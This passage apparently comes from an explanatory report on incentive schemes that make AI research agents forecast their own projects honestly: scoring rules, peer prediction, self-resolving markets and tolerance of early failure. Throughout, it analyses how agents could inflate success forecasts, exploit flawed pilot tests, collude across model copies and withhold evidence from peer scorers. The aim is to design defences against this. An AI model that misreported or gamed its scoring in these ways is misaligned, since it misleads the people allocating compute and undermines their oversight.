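If the private benefit of 0.04 is spread over the two stages in proportion to their compute, getting the first stage funded is worth about 0.02 to the agent, so it will tell the truth about passing the milestone and exaggerate what passing means. The size of the exaggeration hardly matters to it. An agent that knows its project can't succeed, but has an even chance of passing, loses only 0.017 by claiming 0.35, and the allocator then loses 17.5 on average.

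If agents propose their own milestones, they can also pad their records with ones they are almost sure to pass. The allocator should therefore choose the milestone and estimate the second probability from earlier projects that passed it. This works best for familiar kinds of research, because a new kind has no earlier projects to estimate from. If the first stage uses little compute, the allocator may also reject ideas whose advantage appears only at scale.

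### When an early indicator is good enough

The proxy outcomes described earlier for refused projects, such as pilot results, can also replace an outcome that comes too late. Suitable proxies may be hard to find. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) says that in its own field, feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive.

Suppose the allocator uses a pilot's result to calculate the project's probability of success, q, and then gives the agent a reward of 1 − (r − q)². The agent's best report is its expected value of q. Scoring the report against q is therefore as good as scoring it against the outcome if that expected value equals the agent's own belief, p. Inflating a report by d then lowers the expected reward by d², as before, and the penalty arrives before the outcome is known. This condition holds if the allocator calculates q correctly and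 the agent knows nothing about the project's chances that the pilot won't reveal.

For example, suppose 60% of projects with a good pilot eventually succeed, and 10% of those with a poor one. An agent that gives itself a 0.40 chance of a good pilot expects q to average 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is also its chance of success. But another agent may know that its method does well in pilots only because it exploits a flaw in the test. This agent has a 0.90 chance of a good pilot and a 0.10 chance of success whatever the pilot's result. It does best to report 0.55, the average it expects for q.

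A weaker condition is enough if the allocator asks what the agent has observed and works out the probability of success itself. Each possible observation must imply a different forecast of the indicator, a condition that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) call *stochastic relevance* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The allocator turns the agent's statement into the forecast it implies and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The indicator doesn't have to predict success well, but the allocator has to know how it relates to each possible observation.

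### Scoring forecasters against each other

Miller and colleagues used this idea in a method called *peer prediction*, which scores people against each other when an objective outcome doesn't exist or comes too late to motivate anyone. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a pleasant experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has an unpleasant experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer's will be pleasant. If buyers were paid for agreeing, she would therefore say that hers was pleasant too.

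The system converts a buyer's report into a forecast of the next buyer's report, then uses a logarithmic rule to score the forecast against what the next buyer reports. Reporting an unpleasant experience implies a 54% chance that the next report is favorable, and reporting a pleasant one implies 71%. If the next buyer is honest, a buyer who had an unpleasant experience has an expected score of −0.69 if she reports it truthfully and −0.75 if she lies.

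A buyer should be honest only if she expects the next buyer to be. Buyers score higher when they all always report a pleasant experience (ln 0.71 = −0.34 each) than when they are all honest (−0.63 on average), and no buyer can gain by being the only honest one.

People can also agree by relying on information that is easy to get. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give the example of students who grade each other's essays. Two students who look at the same essay form the same impression of its quality 58% of the time, of its writing 82% of the time, and of its length every time. Rewarding agreement therefore gives students a reason to check the length instead of the quality. An expert who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa may even hide this and answer Florida, because most people will. Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying more for information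 that is harder to get, assuming that experts can predict what less informed people will say.

Peer prediction has had some success with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rewarded an answer for helping a separate model predict other models' answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, even though the model that produced the scores was about 60 times smaller. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters did worse. But the paper's theorems cover only an agent that deceives alone, and it leaves collusion largely to further research. The experiment also used questions with known answers, not forecasts of research results.

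### Predicting what good forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method for questions that nobody can settle for decades. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and be unbiased should try to find the right answer, because the other team will probably reach it too.

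They tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale.

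| Incentive | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Match the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Match the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring and scoring on real outcomes worked equally well for the central forecast, but scoring on real outcomes had a small, statistically significant advantage for the full range. The test conditions favored reciprocal scoring, however, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Neither group would have that incentive on a question that takes decades to resolve.

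In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted in summer 2020 how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But both underestimated how many people would die without any sudden change of policy. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. In a survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

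Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But with research proposals, an allocator asks an agent for a report because the agent has run tests that nobody else has seen. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to a panel of outside forecasters who all have the agent's logs.

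### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that lets forecasters profit from private information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast replaces the real outcome. Everyone except the last few forecasters earns

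f ln(r/r′) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − r′)]

where r is the forecaster's own report, r′ is the one before it, and f is the last one. Raising the forecast from 0.20 to 0.30 earns 0.082 if the market closes at 0.40 and loses 0.026 if it closes at 0.20. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster doesn't profit from misleading later forecasters if enough people with new information arrive before the market closes, because their information outweighs the false report. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, the market pays them nothing, so that outcome is less attractive than honest reporting. The proof assumes that all forecasters have the same prior beliefs and that their pieces of information are independent given the true outcome.

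Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests, and some economists doubt that markets that settle on their own prices will work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organizers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected real results to determine their payments, so this case isn't evidence that self-settlement works.

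### Copies that share a mistake

Several copies of one model violate the independence assumption badly. Suppose every copy honestly reports a 0.80 chance that a method works, when the true chance is 0.20. The market closes at 0.80. A different model that correctly changed the forecast to 0.20 would lose 0.83 if later copies changed it back. If the market waited for the real outcome, the same forecast would gain 0.83 on average.

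Copies of a model can also collude without communicating. In Miller and colleagues' example, buyers do best if they all report pleasant experiences, but people might struggle to agree on this. A model can predict what its copies will do from what it would do itself.

Using different models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

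In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. Peer scoring would have penalized the best model for many of the answers it alone got right.

An allocator can reduce the problem by choosing forecasters carefully. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models' outputs by how well software could compress them together. After a correction for chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance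 would produce.

### Keeping an agent away from its own answer key

Every substitute for the final outcome gives the agent a new way to influence its own score. The agent may write the summary that a later forecaster reads or suggest how to judge a pilot. Della Penna's July 2026 paper proposes *settlement factorization*, which lets an agent's report influence the funding decision but not the process that produces the answer it is scored against. Under this rule, the agent can't, for example, choose the forecaster it will be compared with or write the grading criteria.

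The separation is rarely perfect. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual process and an uninfluenced one give to any result, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest payments. Della Penna proves that imperfect separation reduces the expected cost of a lie by at most 2Lε. Honesty is therefore safe if a lie would otherwise cost more than

D + 2Lε

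where D is what the agent can gain from the decision itself. With a Brier score of weight 1, a private benefit of 0.04 and an ε of 0.05, this comes to 0.14. Since inflating a report by d costs d², the guarantee covers only inflations above √0.14, or 0.37. With perfect separation it would cover everything above 0.20.

The allocator can reduce ε by using a more expensive, fully independent evaluation for a random share of projects. If the loss from a lie would otherwise be 0.10, slightly more than 40% of the evaluations must be independent. The agent must not be able to predict or influence which projects are evaluated independently.

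Della Penna also shows that it matters which peers' reports go into the answer key. In one model, advisers with independent evidence are each right 70% of the time, and the system pays them according to the group's decision and the real outcome. A single report rarely changes the decision, so an adviser loses little by lying. With 9 advisers, lying lowers an adviser's expected payment by at most 14% of the difference between the highest and lowest payments, and with 51 the loss is at most 0.14%. If the system instead compares each adviser with the majority of the others, the loss is about 30% with 9 advisers and 40% with 51. But this depends on the advisers having independent evidence, which copies don't have.

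### Tolerating early failure

Milestones and early indicators give agents quick feedback, but they may also discourage exploration. The economist Gustavo Manso studied this conflict in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In a simplified version of his argument, an agent chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two rounds. The familiar method works half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, working 70% of the time, or bad, working 20% of the time, so it works 45% of the time on average. An agent that tries the new method in round one can keep it if it works and return to the familiar method if it doesn't.

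| Choice in round one | Expected successes in round one | Expected successes in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New method | 0.45 | 0.54 |

If each success earns the same amount, the agent expects 1.00 successes with the familiar method and 0.99 with the new one, so it won't explore. It will explore if only success in round two earns anything. The allocator may want this exploration because others can use what the agent learns long after round two. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success. The contract may even reward early failure, which can be a sign that the agent tried something new.

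Florian Ederer and Manso tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They started with a previous manager's strategy in a mediocre location, and could change the location, the price and the recipe. One group received a fixed wage, another half the profits from every round, and a third half the profits from only the last ten rounds. By the final round, about 60% of the fixed-wage group were selling at the best location, compared with 40% of those paid for every round and 80% of those paid only for the later rounds. In other groups, the threat of being stopped halfway for low profits discouraged exploration, but less so when participants were guaranteed a payment if stopped.

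*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, also provides evidence from working scientists. It compares 73 biomedical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who mostly relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds people for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and phases out support gradually. NIH grants usually fund a specific project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on the project's results.

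After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the institute's support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Its researchers also produced 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. But tolerance for failure may not explain the whole difference. The institute did not choose its researchers at random and may have recognized promise that was not evident from their records. It also gave them generous funding and prestige.

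### Wrong forecasts and failed projects

An allocator that tolerates failed projects can still penalize inaccurate forecasts. An agent that gives a pilot a 0.20 chance of working gets a Brier score of 0.96 if it fails and 0.36 if it works (higher is better), so the agent scores worse when the result is the one it thought less likely. Under the fee-and-prize contract, by contrast, an agent with a 0.50 chance of success loses its fee half the time, even if it reports honestly.

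A Brier score favors predictable projects, so it can still discourage exploration. The allocator can correct this by scoring a separate forecaster on the same project and subtracting that score from the agent's. This doesn't change the agent's best report. If the other forecast is r₀, an honest agent expects to earn (p − r₀)², which is never negative, so uncertain projects no longer put it at a disadvantage. But the agent then earns more when the other forecaster knows less, which gives it a reason to withhold evidence from that forecaster.

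When a milestone fails, the allocator can stop the project without reducing the agent's chances of getting its next one funded. The allocator could also guarantee the agent a small budget after a failure, like the guaranteed payment in Ederer and Manso's experiment. But a guarantee that only funded agents can get makes funding more attractive, which strengthens the motive to inflate reports.

Tolerance also gives dishonest agents more time. Suppose an agent claims a 0.20 chance of success for one project each quarter, and each result takes three years. An honest agent would have more than a 5% chance of failing 13 times in a row, so the allocator doesn't have strong evidence of inflation until the fourteenth straight failure. That result arrives more than six years after the first project starts. By then the allocator has funded 12 more projects whose results it hasn't seen.
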